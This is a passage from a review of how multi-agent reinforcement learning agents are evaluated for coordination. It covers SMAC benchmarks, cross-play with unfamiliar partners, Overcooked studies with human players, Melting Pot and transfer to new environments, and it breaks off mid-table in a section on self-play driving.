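A blind team can still be coordinated. If every unit has learned to fire at the same enemy at the same moment, each unit's shots are worth more because of what the others do, just as two defenders can coordinate by agreeing before the match to take one side each. When a blind team succeeds, the battle doesn't require agents to respond to one another, so a high win rate there is not evidence that agents can do so.

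In a second test, Ellis and colleagues took teams trained normally with QMIX and tried to predict the network's estimate of future reward from the time step alone. The typical error was only 5–10% of the average estimate for most of a battle. This is weaker evidence than the blind teams' wins, because a small difference in estimated reward can change which action an agent chooses.

Ellis and colleagues then redesigned the benchmark as SMACv2. Each battle now has randomly chosen unit types and starting positions, and units have their true sight and attack ranges instead of one range for all. A blind team did not learn to play any of the new battles well. Normal teams won about half of the battles with equal numbers, but very few with 20 units against 23. MAPPO did no better than IPPO, a version without the central information, so that information helped little in training for these battles.

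Random starts force agents to use what they observe, but not to rely on their teammates. Ellis and colleagues argue that agents need to rely on each other only when one observes something that matters to another's choice and that the other can't see or infer. SMAC rarely creates such situations because units can see further than they can shoot. An agent can simply attack whatever enemy it sees.

They therefore added a variant in which the first agent to spot an enemy always sees it when it is in range, while each teammate has only a probability p of being able to see it at all. They also had to remove the list of permitted actions, because it would have revealed the hidden enemies that an agent could attack. With p = 1, teams of six almost always beat five enemies in some of the battles. With p = 0, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and p = 0.5 was hardly better. The agents could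 not send messages, so they could share what they saw only through their behaviour, which they evidently did not learn to do well.

### Counting coordination failures

*Coordination Matters* counts specific mistakes. In its test environment, agents choose tasks spread over a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a time step. Three agents choosing one task would count as one conflict and two idle agents.

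Cardei, Landers and Doryab trained teams with different learning methods and compared the methods in pairs. In 121 of the 276 comparisons, the two methods' returns were within 1% of each other. In 31 of these near-ties, one method had at least twice as many conflicts as the other, and in 38, one had at least twice as much forced idling.

They also retrained teams with a penalty for each agent that lost out in a conflict. Conflicts fell by 22%, 12% and 4% with three learning methods, while task return changed by less than 0.4%. Teams can therefore differ in how well they coordinate and still earn nearly the same return. But a conflict in this environment delays the losing agents by only one time step, so the experiment also shows that some coordination failures have little effect on return.

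A low count can also be misleading, because robots that do almost nothing seldom get in each other's way. In a simulated warehouse with narrow shared aisles, a team of four robots trained with MAPPO had to cancel only 0.16% of its movements because robots blocked each other, compared with 2.3% for an IPPO team. But the MAPPO team made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the IPPO team made 2.7.

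A new measure of coordination needs to be tested before it is used to judge trained agents. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against circular reasoning, in which researchers justify a measure by showing that trained agents score badly on it, when the measure is their only evidence that the agents coordinate badly. The paper therefore checks one of its measures of turn-taking on hand-built sequences with known properties, such as one to four of the five agents being permanently idle, before applying it to learned behaviour.

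### Comparing a pair with its parts

Atif and colleagues' measure of whether a pair beats its parts is zero for two hunters who act independently. If C is the number of captures per step, the measure for trained predators A and B is

C(A, B) − C(A, random) − C(random, B) + C(random, random),

where "random" is a partner that moves at random. Suppose two random predators make one capture in 100 steps, each trained predator makes four with a random partner, and the trained pair makes seven. The pair is seven times as good as the random one, but it scores 7 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 0. All of its success comes from individual skill. With nine captures it would score 2.

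They also recorded how often both predators were next to the prey at a capture, and how often they flanked it (stood on opposite sides). They counted a pair as coordinated only if it beat its parts and also caught prey together or flanked it more often than random predators facing the same prey. The random baseline matters because independent behaviour can resemble teamwork, as with the boxes that OpenAI's hiders locked. They wrote down their predictions and the rules for judging them before measuring the trained agents.

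On the smaller of two grids, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina. However, they flanked less than random ones in 21 of the 24, mostly approaching from the same side, and the pair outperformed its individual members in only two. Both of those advantages disappeared when the predators always took their best move, instead of moving at random 10% of the time as in training. On the larger grid, the predators showed no coordination. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce much the same pattern, which an observer could easily mistake for cooperative hunting.

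The larger grid also provided an example of false coordination. Many of the agents' actions had equal estimated values, and some versions of the program broke ties by choosing the first action on the list, a move to the right. Predators that used this rule moved more alike than predators that broke ties at random. They therefore scored higher on a measure of how well one predator's move predicted the other's, although they still gained nothing from hunting together.

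The measure did detect a benefit when there was one. In one setting with fast prey on the small grid, predators that chose their moves as a pair outperformed their parts and made two captures in 24 steps instead of 41. But one predator could always catch prey alone, so the task never required teamwork. The agents also used tables of values instead of neural networks, and the results may not carry over to larger teams or more complex games.

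Researchers also cannot simply apply the formula to win rates, because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a random pair wins 50% of its matches, each trained agent wins 90% with a random partner, and the trained pair wins 100%. The score is 100 − 90 − 90 + 50 = −30, even though the trained pair could not have done better. The measure needs a result with no upper limit, such as the number of flags captured.

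## Experiments that pair agents with unfamiliar partners

In cross-play, researchers pair an agent with a partner that mastered the same task in a separate training run. This is more revealing than pairing it with a partner that moves at random, as Atif and colleagues did for comparison, because a random partner is a poor teammate for any agent. Two agents that each do very well with their usual partners can still fail together because they have learned different conventions. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner at the first meeting, without further training.

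### Two agents in a corridor

Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, much as in an example from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide.

An agent that learns by self-play meets only copies of itself. Suppose it happens to start out keeping left 60% of the time. Keeping left then succeeds in 60% of meetings and keeping right in 40%, so training makes keeping left more likely. This makes keeping left succeed even more often, until the agent always keeps left and always gets past its copy. If it had started at 40%, it would have learned to always keep right.

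Agents from the same training run therefore succeed together 100% of the time. Two agents from different runs either always pass or always collide, depending on whether their runs settled on the same side. If a run is equally likely to settle on either side, the average success rate in cross-play is 50%, the same as for agents that choose sides at random.

More generally, if a proportion q of training runs settles on the left, then

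average cross-play success = q² + (1 − q)².

With q = 0.9 this is 82%, although the agents are no more adaptable than before. A high cross-play score may only mean that most runs made the same choice. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out this risk in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, so they also paired agents that had learned by different methods.

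Jha and colleagues tested agents on a similar problem, in which two agents started on opposite sides of a grid and earned a reward for standing on different goal squares. Self-play agents from separate runs coordinated poorly with each other, even on the layout they had trained on.

Competition against other teams doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the two agents are teammates in Capture the Flag and often lose the match when they collide. Competition will then favour teams that avoid collisions, but a team that always keeps left is exactly as strong as one that always keeps right, so neither has a reason to change. If opponents learn to ambush players on the left, the team may have to switch sides, but both members will learn to switch together.

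Competition creates an autocurriculum between teams, but not within a team. Jha and colleagues point out that once two teammates have found a convention that works, neither gains by trying another one alone.

Training a population together may not prepare agents for unfamiliar partners either. If 60% of the population keeps left, an agent that keeps left gets past 60% of its partners, so training pushes all the agents towards keeping left. To learn to watch which way its partner is going, an agent has to meet some partners that keep left and some that keep right.

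Carroll and colleagues give another reason why success against people doesn't carry over to cooperation with them. An agent that expects perfect play scores more than it expected when an opponent makes a mistake, but less when a partner does. In one of their examples, an agent chooses the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 because the human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent chooses a move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the human partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

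### People and self-play agents in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested agents with unfamiliar partners in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both players receive 20 points for each soup. They have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other.

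There were five kitchens, each with a different coordination problem:

- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a separate area that suits different parts of the job.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, where both players should walk in the same direction.
- In Forced Coordination, one player can reach the ingredients and the other can reach the pots, so neither can serve a soup alone.
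- In Counter Circuit, players can carry onions around a long counter, but passing them across it is faster.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, some in populations of three, and some with a model of human play. The model was a network trained to predict people's actions from roughly eight recorded games per kitchen. The self-play and population agents did extremely well with their training partners. They did much worse than the agents trained with the human model when each was paired with a second model of human play, which none of them had trained with.

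In the experiment with real people, 60 participants each played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In some cases, a person playing with this agent scored higher than two people playing together.

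The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the participants were mainly testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. With these games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but the advantage over the population agent remained.

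The self-play agents' failures seemed to come from conventions that their human partners didn't share. In Asymmetric Advantages, these agents used only one of the two pots. If their partner began filling the other one, they stood waiting for a soup from their usual pot. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population agents usually stuck to one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way. The agent that had trained with the human model stuck to the shorter route when it was fetching a soup, but tended to adapt to its partner's route when it was carrying onions.

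Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, later saw such conventions directly in eight separately trained agents. They looked at what each agent did when holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring. Some mostly went up, which starts a clockwise trip, and others mostly went right, which starts an anticlockwise one. As in the corridor problem, two agents with different conventions could block each other.

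### Training with partners of varied skill

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* tested Fictitious Co-Play, a way to produce better partners without recording any human games. DeepMind first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they could settle on different conventions. It kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96 versions, which no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

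DeepMind recruited 114 people online to compare this agent with three others, one trained by self-play, one in a population of 32, and one with a model of human play. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens, which now had tomatoes instead of onions. The partners came in random order, and after every two games participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They earned ten cents for each dish served, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

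People served significantly more dishes with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other agent. In each kitchen, it did about as well as the best of the others, or better. People preferred it to every alternative, although the preference over the agent that had trained with a human model was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

DeepMind also removed parts of the method and tested the resulting agents with simulated partners. The table gives the average number of dishes per game.

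| Partners in training | With a model of human play | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels of skill | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Three levels of skill, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

The agent in the last row also trained with 32 separate partners, all of them experts, so it could have met different conventions. With the human model, it still delivered less than half as many dishes as the standard agent. Dropping the less skilled partners also made a large difference in games with real people. An agent therefore has to cope with partners who are slow, stand still or make mistakes, as well as with different conventions, and it doesn't learn this by training only with experts.

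The number of training partners mattered less. When paired with the human model, the agent made 8.4 deliveries after training with four self-play partners and their earlier versions, and 10.6 after training with 32. Increasing the number to 128 barely raised deliveries further.

In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used its preferred pot about 55% of the time and people used theirs about 57%, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that people blocked it less often. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

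An agent trained with varied partners can still fail to do what a person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a game with both onions and tomatoes, in which a person tried to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all learned to maximise the score, so it had presumably never trained with a partner that simply preferred tomatoes.

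### Scores and preferences in later Overcooked studies

Another approach is to search deliberately for different conventions rather than rely on separate training runs to produce them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Only CoMeDi, the agent trained with deliberately varied conventions, scored above the average of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner. The evidence for this advantage is weak (p = 0.045), but the study also found that participants followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned only the most common one would have suited only some of them.

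Jha and colleagues found that people scored highest with one agent but preferred others. They asked 80 people to play in the Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit kitchen and rate each partner on seven questions. Scores were highest with E3T, a self-play agent that learned to predict its partner's actions and trained with a partner that sometimes acted at random. People gave better ratings to agents that had trained across many kitchens. One of these, which had not trained in either test kitchen, collided with people least often.

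Jha and colleagues suggest that this agent moved out of people's way even when doing so lowered the score. It may also have gone along with people who were playing badly, which would lower the score further. An agent that does most of the cooking itself can earn more points and still be an annoying partner. DeepMind had seen a milder case in its earlier study. The agent from the population of 32 and the agent that trained with a human model earned similar scores with people, but people clearly preferred the one that trained with a human model.

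Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens and compared it with five other agents. In the same two kitchens, 73 people scored highest with the new agent. They also rated it the most adaptable, and less frustrating and less of a hindrance than the others. The comparison did not include E3T.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs that their agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it could put its onion in the nearest pot or in another pot that needed only one more. It usually chose the nearest pot when paired with a well-trained agent, relying on that partner to help fill it, but more often completed the other soup itself when paired with a poorly trained agent. The network's internal estimate of a human partner's skill also roughly matched how much Overcooked experience people said they had.

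In most of these experiments, the agent can see what its partner is doing. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a version of Counter Circuit in which the agent sees only a five-by-five area around itself, so its partner is often out of sight. An agent that predicted its partner's intentions did better than the other methods tested. All 12 of its partners were simulated, and they had different preferences.

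### Melting Pot

Overcooked has only two players and one kind of task, whereas DeepMind's Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners in many games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games and about 85 tests. The second version has more than 50 games and 250 tests.

Each test places agents in a familiar game with unfamiliar players. Researchers may train their agents in the game however they like, but not with the test's own players, called the background population. DeepMind trained these players in advance and gave many of them special rewards to produce particular habits. In one game, for example, some players clean a shared river only if others do too.

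The result of a test is the average return of the agents under examination, R. The background players' returns do not count. DeepMind converts R to a score,

score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst),

where R_worst and R_best are the worst and best results of any agent on that test. The worst is often an agent that moves at random, and the best is often one that trained on the test itself.

Some tests place a few strangers among mostly familiar players to see whether the group's way of cooperating survives. In others, the agent joins a group of strangers and has to work out their conventions. A third type fills every position with copies of a single agent. In a game about running chemical reactions, one method did well in training and badly in this third type of test. Some of its agents had learned specialised roles and relied on others to do the rest, which was efficient but depended on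 having the right mix of teammates.

Agents that shared rewards in training often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents rewarded individually. This happened in a game based on the stag hunt, in which two players do best if both choose the risky cooperative option, but a player who chooses it alone gets little. Agents with shared rewards did about as well in training as agents with individual rewards, but their test scores were closer to those of random play. Sharing rewards had removed competition from their training, so they had met only cooperative partners and couldn't protect themselves from players who didn't cooperate.

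*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents trained with standard learning methods scored close to random in tests on the cooking games and on a version of Capture the Flag in which players paint the ground. In one cooking test, an agent that moved at random did better than all the trained ones. The background players were good cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered.

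These scores reflect more than coordination with strangers. In the 2021 version, no method learned to cook even with its training partners, so failure with new partners was to be expected. The Capture the Flag tests include unfamiliar opponents as well as unfamiliar teammates. Agapiou and colleagues warn that they did not tune the methods carefully and that the scores give a rough indication of what standard methods achieve. The clearest evidence about coordination with strangers comes from games such as the stag hunt, where agents did well in training and badly in the test.

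### Human teammates in Dota 2 and Honor of Kings

At the event where OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI also staged an exhibition game in which each team combined people and agents. The agents had trained only with copies of themselves, yet they could evidently play alongside people. This evidence is informal, and because both teams were mixed, the result can't show how a mixed team compares with five people or five agents.

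Carroll and colleagues suggest that mixed teams of humans and agents may have played well in Dota 2, as in Capture the Flag, because the agents were individually strong. After all, a human teammate can't use the channel OpenAI Five's copies use to share what they observe. A proper test would replace one agent with an equally strong player who had learned separately, and measure how much the team's results fell.

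Tencent's researchers have studied human-agent teams in Honor of Kings more systematically. In one approach, people and agents send each other short commands about where to go and what to do there. In another, agents are rewarded for improving a human teammate's results beyond what that person would achieve with the standard agents. The second approach makes helping a teammate a separate aim from winning the match, which is all that a win rate measures.

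### Rules, self-play and human-like training in a herding game

The most recent comparison of agents as partners for people is *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, November 2026). In its game, a person and an agent herd three to five cows into a circle in the middle of a field. Each player sees the field from their own position, and a cow moves away when a player comes within ten metres. The two players have to divide the cows between them without talking.

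All three kinds of agent used the same model of human walking and differed only in how they chose the next cow:

- The heuristic agent followed rules from earlier studies of human players. It preferred cows that were close to it in angle and further from its partner. If two cows were in line with the circle, it went for the further one first and collected the other on the way.
- The self-play agent learned by playing with other learning agents of the same kind.
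- The "human-sensitive" agent learned by playing with the heuristic agent, which stood in for a person.

The final sample was 62 students, with 22 assigned to the heuristic agent and 20 to each of the other two. Each student played 24 rounds with the same kind of partner, and the analysis covers the last 18. The researchers compared both players' choices and paths with those of human pairs in the same game, on a scale from 0 to 1.

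The heuristic agent played most like a person, followed by the human-sensitive agent and then the self-play agent. With five cows, its choices scored 0.03 higher than the human-sensitive agent's and 0.06 higher than the self-play agent's. For paths, the differences were 0.07 and 0.12. This order is unsurprising because the heuristic agent's rules came from observations of people playing this game.

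The kind of partner had much less effect on the students. Their paths were equally typical of human play in all three groups. The groups' choices differed only in rounds with five cows, where students paired with the heuristic agent chose more typically than those paired with the human-sensitive agent. Students paired with the self-play agent did not differ significantly from either group.

The study does not report how quickly the mixed teams finished or what the students thought of their partners, so it shows which agent behaved most like a person but not which was the best teammate. These can differ, because two people may herd cows inefficiently, and an agent that compensates for its partner's habits will look less like a typical person. The self-play agent chose unusual targets, but this did not noticeably disrupt the students' play.

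### Why the mixed teams in Capture the Flag did well

In DeepMind's Capture the Flag tournament, pairs of one person and one agent captured more flags than pairs of people, and participants rated the agents as more collaborative than human players. This seems to contradict the Overcooked results. The training, the task and the measure could each explain the difference.

Population training probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. Carroll and colleagues trained agents in a population of three, and these did no better with people than self-play agents. DeepMind's cooking population had 32 members and did better than self-play. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* suggests that a population of three may be too small to stay varied. The Capture the Flag population, with 30 agents, was nearly as large as DeepMind's cooking population. But even agents from the population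 of 32 were worse partners for people than the Fictitious Co-Play agent. OpenAI Five had no population of different agents, and its mixed teams also seemed to play well.

The Capture the Flag agents also had the advantage of training on a new maze in every match. Jha and colleagues found that training across many kitchens improves cooperation with unfamiliar partners, so the mazes may have prepared the agents for new teammates as well as new maps.

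The task offers a stronger explanation. Suppose a pair's score is

a + b + c,

where a and b are what the two players would achieve independently, and c is what they gain or lose by playing together. Let an agent capture ten flags independently and a person two (the numbers are invented). If they get in each other's way and lose three, the mixed pair still captures nine. Two people who cooperate well enough to gain an extra flag capture only 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The mixed pair wins easily, although its coordination is worse.

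In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a and b are both zero, so the whole score depends on cooperation. In Coordination Ring, a partner who goes the wrong way can stop all work. In Capture the Flag, a teammate who takes an unexpected route usually does much less damage. A skilled agent can therefore make up for poor coordination in Capture the Flag, but often can't in a kitchen.

The measures also differ, since DeepMind's tournament compared agents with people as partners, while the Overcooked studies mostly compared agents with one another. An agent can be a better partner than the average person and still be worse than an agent with more suitable training. Carroll and colleagues made both comparisons, and people sometimes scored more with the best agent than with a human partner.

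The available evidence therefore points mainly to the task and the measure. Researchers could test this by pairing equally skilled Capture the Flag agents from separate training runs. If these pairs captured fewer flags than pairs from the same run, the loss would have to come from poorer coordination.

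## Tests in unfamiliar environments

Most experiments with unfamiliar partners take place in an environment the agents trained in. Some researchers have also changed the environment, by rearranging it, setting a different task or moving the agents to another simulator. How well the agents cope depends on what changed and how varied their training was.

### A ladder of novelty

An environment can be new in several ways, listed here roughly from the smallest change to the largest:

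- A new map under the same rules. Walls and objects are in different places, but everything works as before. The unseen mazes in Capture the Flag belong here, and so do new kitchens in Overcooked.
- Changed rules. The aim is the same, but different things are possible, rewarded or penalised. Updates to Dota 2 during OpenAI Five's training are one example. Driving simulators that disagree about what counts as running a red light are another.
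- A new task with the same objects. An agent that has built forts from boxes in hide-and-seek now has to put a box on each of several marked spots.
- A different world. The objects, the physics or the agent's senses are different. Moving a driving policy to a simulator built by someone else is a small step in this direction, and moving it to a real car is a much larger one.

Tests also differ in whether the agent may keep learning. In a zero-shot test, the agent gets no further training. In a fine-tuning test, it continues training on the new task, and researchers compare how fast and how well it learns with an agent that starts from scratch.

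### Self-play in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains one agent by self-play but keeps changing the environment. Let S(π, π′, m) be the average score of policies π and π′ in environment m. Three training methods then maximise different quantities:

- self-play in a single environment m₀: S(π, π, m₀);
- Fictitious Co-Play: the average of S(π, p, m₀) over varied partners p;
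- CEC: the average of S(π, π, m) over many environments m.

The game in which two agents must stand on different goal squares suggests why a CEC agent might cooperate well with others even though it plays only with itself in training. If the squares never move, agents from separate runs can learn opposite habits, like the agents in the corridor. If the squares and starting positions keep changing, no fixed habit such as "red goes up, blue goes down" works. The agents need a rule based on what they see, such as going to the nearer square, and agents from separate runs are more likely to learn the same rule.

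Jha and colleagues tested CEC agents from separate runs on a layout left out of training. The agents scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for perfect responses. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play did better than self-play agents on the one layout they had trained on, but failed when the goals moved.

CEC was much less successful when there were more ways to cooperate. Jha and colleagues added a second pair of goal squares, which doubled the number of successful arrangements from two to four. CEC's score with unfamiliar partners fell to 0.404 on the standard layout and from 0.966 to 0.446 on new ones. The researchers call this a slight reduction, although the scores fell by more than half. CEC still did better than Fictitious Co-Play, which scored 0.251 on the layout it had trained on and 0.005 on new ones. Training in varied environments therefore prevents some arbitrary conventions but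 not all.

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates Overcooked kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, then places pots, onions, plates and serving points at random, making sure that the players can still make soup. It also rotates some kitchens by 90 degrees. The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The five standard arrangements never appeared in CEC's training.

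The other agents each trained in one of the standard kitchens, using ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, which pairs the agent with a partly random partner. All the agents trained for three billion steps. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero every time. Jha and colleagues believe these agents had learned sequences of movements, such as walking to the third square from the left, instead of the steps of making soup.

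The scores of zero are unsurprising, because these agents had only ever seen a pot in its usual place. The results in the five standard kitchens are more informative. There, CEC agents from separate runs scored higher together, on average, than separately trained agents of any other kind, even though the other agents had the advantage of being familiar with those kitchens.

In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent had learned to walk clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled together. A CEC agent could work with both, so the CEC agents' coordination was not just a result of their all having learned the same route.

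Jha and colleagues then trained copies of a CEC agent for another 100 million steps of self-play in a single standard kitchen. The extra training improved the copies' cooperation with new partners in that kitchen but made them perform worse in the 100 new kitchens.

In the experiment with 80 people, the E3T agent earned the highest scores, but it had trained in the kitchen where it was tested. Both test kitchens were new to the CEC agent, yet people scored significantly more with it than with the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had also trained in the test kitchen. Some participants also played with self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in a different kitchen. These agents were of little use, and people rated them the most frustrating.

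### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues' first attempt to combine the benefits of varied partners and varied kitchens failed. They trained CEC agents with a partner that sometimes acted at random, as in E3T. In the standard kitchens, these agents averaged 28 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 131 for ordinary CEC. But in the 100 new kitchens, they beat the agents that had specialised in one kitchen, by 58 points to 42.

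Jha and colleagues suspected that the combination needed a larger network and longer training. The choice of partner may also have been a problem, because a partner that acts at random makes mistakes but has no consistent habits the agent could learn to adapt to.

Zhang and colleagues' Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), published in November 2026, uses trained partners instead. It follows the two stages of Fictitious Co-Play, but both the partners and the new agent train in many generated kitchens.

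The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. It maximises

E[ S(π, p, m) ] − λL,

where the average covers both partners p and kitchens m, L is the prediction error, and λ sets how much the error counts. The next state of the kitchen depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent can predict it well only by learning to anticipate the partner.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. All the methods worked with familiar partners and goal positions. When the goals moved, agents from ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed. CEC agents coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, CEC agents earned about half as much reward as CECP agents.

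This seems to contradict Jha and colleagues' finding that varied environments are enough. The difference between the two games may explain the discrepancy. If each agent is close to a different goal, agents that must split up can each go to the nearer one. Agents that must meet still have to agree on a goal, and moving the goals around does not settle which one they should choose.

In Overcooked, CECP agents from separate training runs did better together than agents trained by any other method tested, both in the five standard kitchens and in 100 new ones. They also did best when paired with a model of human play. In the experiment with 73 people, CECP's lead over CEC and over each of the four methods that vary only the partners was statistically significant, even though only those four had trained in the two kitchens used.

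The combination therefore beat either kind of variety alone, but some of its advantage may have had other causes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, CECP's scores with unfamiliar partners clearly fell. A fairer comparison would give the same task to a CEC agent. CECP also used seven times as much training in total as a single CEC agent, because its six partners and the final agent each trained for three billion steps.

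CECP's partners were not unusually varied either. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in each group of partners differed in their choice of action in the same situation, with zero meaning no difference. CECP's partners scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and well below the 0.43 of CoMeDi, which is designed to find different conventions. CECP's lead over these two methods must therefore have come from something other than partner variety, such as the varied kitchens or the prediction task.

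### The generator's range

An agent trained for three billion steps, at 256 steps per game, plays about 12 million games. It can therefore see at most about one in ten billion of the kitchens that Jha and colleagues' program can generate. Its success in new kitchens is generalisation, because it can't have memorised them.

However, all these kitchens fit on a nine-by-nine grid, have two cooks and contain the same kinds of equipment. The five standard kitchens were also partly familiar to the CEC and CECP agents, which had trained in kitchens with the same walls but with the objects in other places. Neither study tested a larger kitchen, a third cook or a different recipe.

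Training on generated environments rewards whatever works within the generator's range. An agent can therefore come to depend on something that is true of every generated kitchen, and testing it on more kitchens from the same generator won't reveal this. For example, if no kitchen is more than nine squares wide, the agent never has to plan a longer trip, and increasing the number of kitchens from a million to 10¹⁷ doesn't change that.

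Researchers can find out what an agent depends on only by testing it outside the range of conditions it was trained on. DeepMind did this on a small scale in Capture the Flag, with larger mazes and different team sizes, and the agents coped. The alternative is to widen the training range to include more of the conditions the agent might meet.

### Generated games in XLand

DeepMind tried the second approach in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that it described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. XLand generates both landscapes and games, building each player's goal from simple relations such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow cube. The agent receives its goal along with images from its own viewpoint. Some games are cooperative and others competitive. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal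 is to stay out of sight.

Each agent in the final generation had 200 billion steps of experience in 3.4 million different tasks. Together, the agents had played about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes. The training program kept adjusting the selection of tasks so that they were neither too easy nor too hard.

DeepMind then tested the agents on games that it had kept out of training, including hand-designed versions of hide-and-seek, Capture the Flag and tag. On the ladder, these are new tasks with the same objects. Without further training, the agents earned at least some reward in every test game that a person could solve. With about 30 minutes of fine-tuning, they could also adapt to difficult new tasks that agents starting from scratch did not learn at all in that time.

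Earning some reward is a low standard, though, and the agents often did not know the best way to play. DeepMind saw them move objects around until they happened to reach their goal. This works in a game where the agent can recognise success and mistakes do little harm, but it would work less well in a team whose members need to anticipate one another. The XLand tests were also limited because every test game used the same physics and the same kinds of objects and relations as the training games.

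### Hide-and-seek skills in other tasks

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had trained on only one game. Baker and colleagues devised five tests, with the same kinds of objects, to find out whether the agents had learned anything about boxes and ramps that would be useful elsewhere. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from scratch and with curiosity-driven agents, which had been rewarded for reaching rarely visited states.

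| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall, and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity-driven training |
| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box in an area with six rooms, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get in and out of rooms without doors | Slightly better than both alternatives |
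| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked spots | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter out of boxes around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

In four of the tests, the agents continued training on the new task. In Object Counting, Baker and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only a classifier that read the answer from the network's memory.

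The Shelter Construction result is the most surprising. The agents had built forts in many millions of games, yet this did not help them build a shelter around a cylinder.

Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills were "entangled", and therefore hard to reuse separately. For instance, an agent may have learned to move a box only as part of a longer routine that includes watching for seekers and finding a wall to build against. They suspect that in the three tests where hide-and-seek training helped, the agents reused their representation of the scene, such as where the objects are, and not the skills themselves.

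Baker and colleagues tested agents from different stages of hide-and-seek training, during which the agents progressed through six strategies. Later agents did better in the tests of finding their way and remembering places, but the stage of training made no consistent difference in the two building tests. The evidence is limited because they ran most comparisons only three times.

All five tests also use only one agent, so they measure how well individual skills carried over to new tasks, but not whether a pair of hiders that had learned to divide the work would also do so when building something else.

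### Self-play driving in other simulators

Driving provides a test outside the training generator. Each driver has its own destination and reward, so drivers aren't a team, but they still have to coordinate. For example, whether a driver can safely enter a junction depends on whether the other driver waits.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of human driving. A full training run in their simulator, Gigaflow, covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. Gigaflow stretched, skewed and mirrored eight artificial maps, with 136 km of road in total, to make 128 variants. Up to 150 road users at a time travelled to random destinations.

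One network controlled every agent in Gigaflow, but the agents behaved differently. They varied in size, from pedestrians to large vehicles, and in the weight they gave to collisions, comfort and red lights. Each had access to its own settings but not the others'. Gigaflow also made some agents temporarily unable to detect other vehicles and made others brake for no reason. The policy therefore encountered a wide variety of behaviour even though it only drove with copies of itself.

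Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested it, without further training, on three benchmarks that other groups had developed:

| Benchmark | Test drives | Other vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
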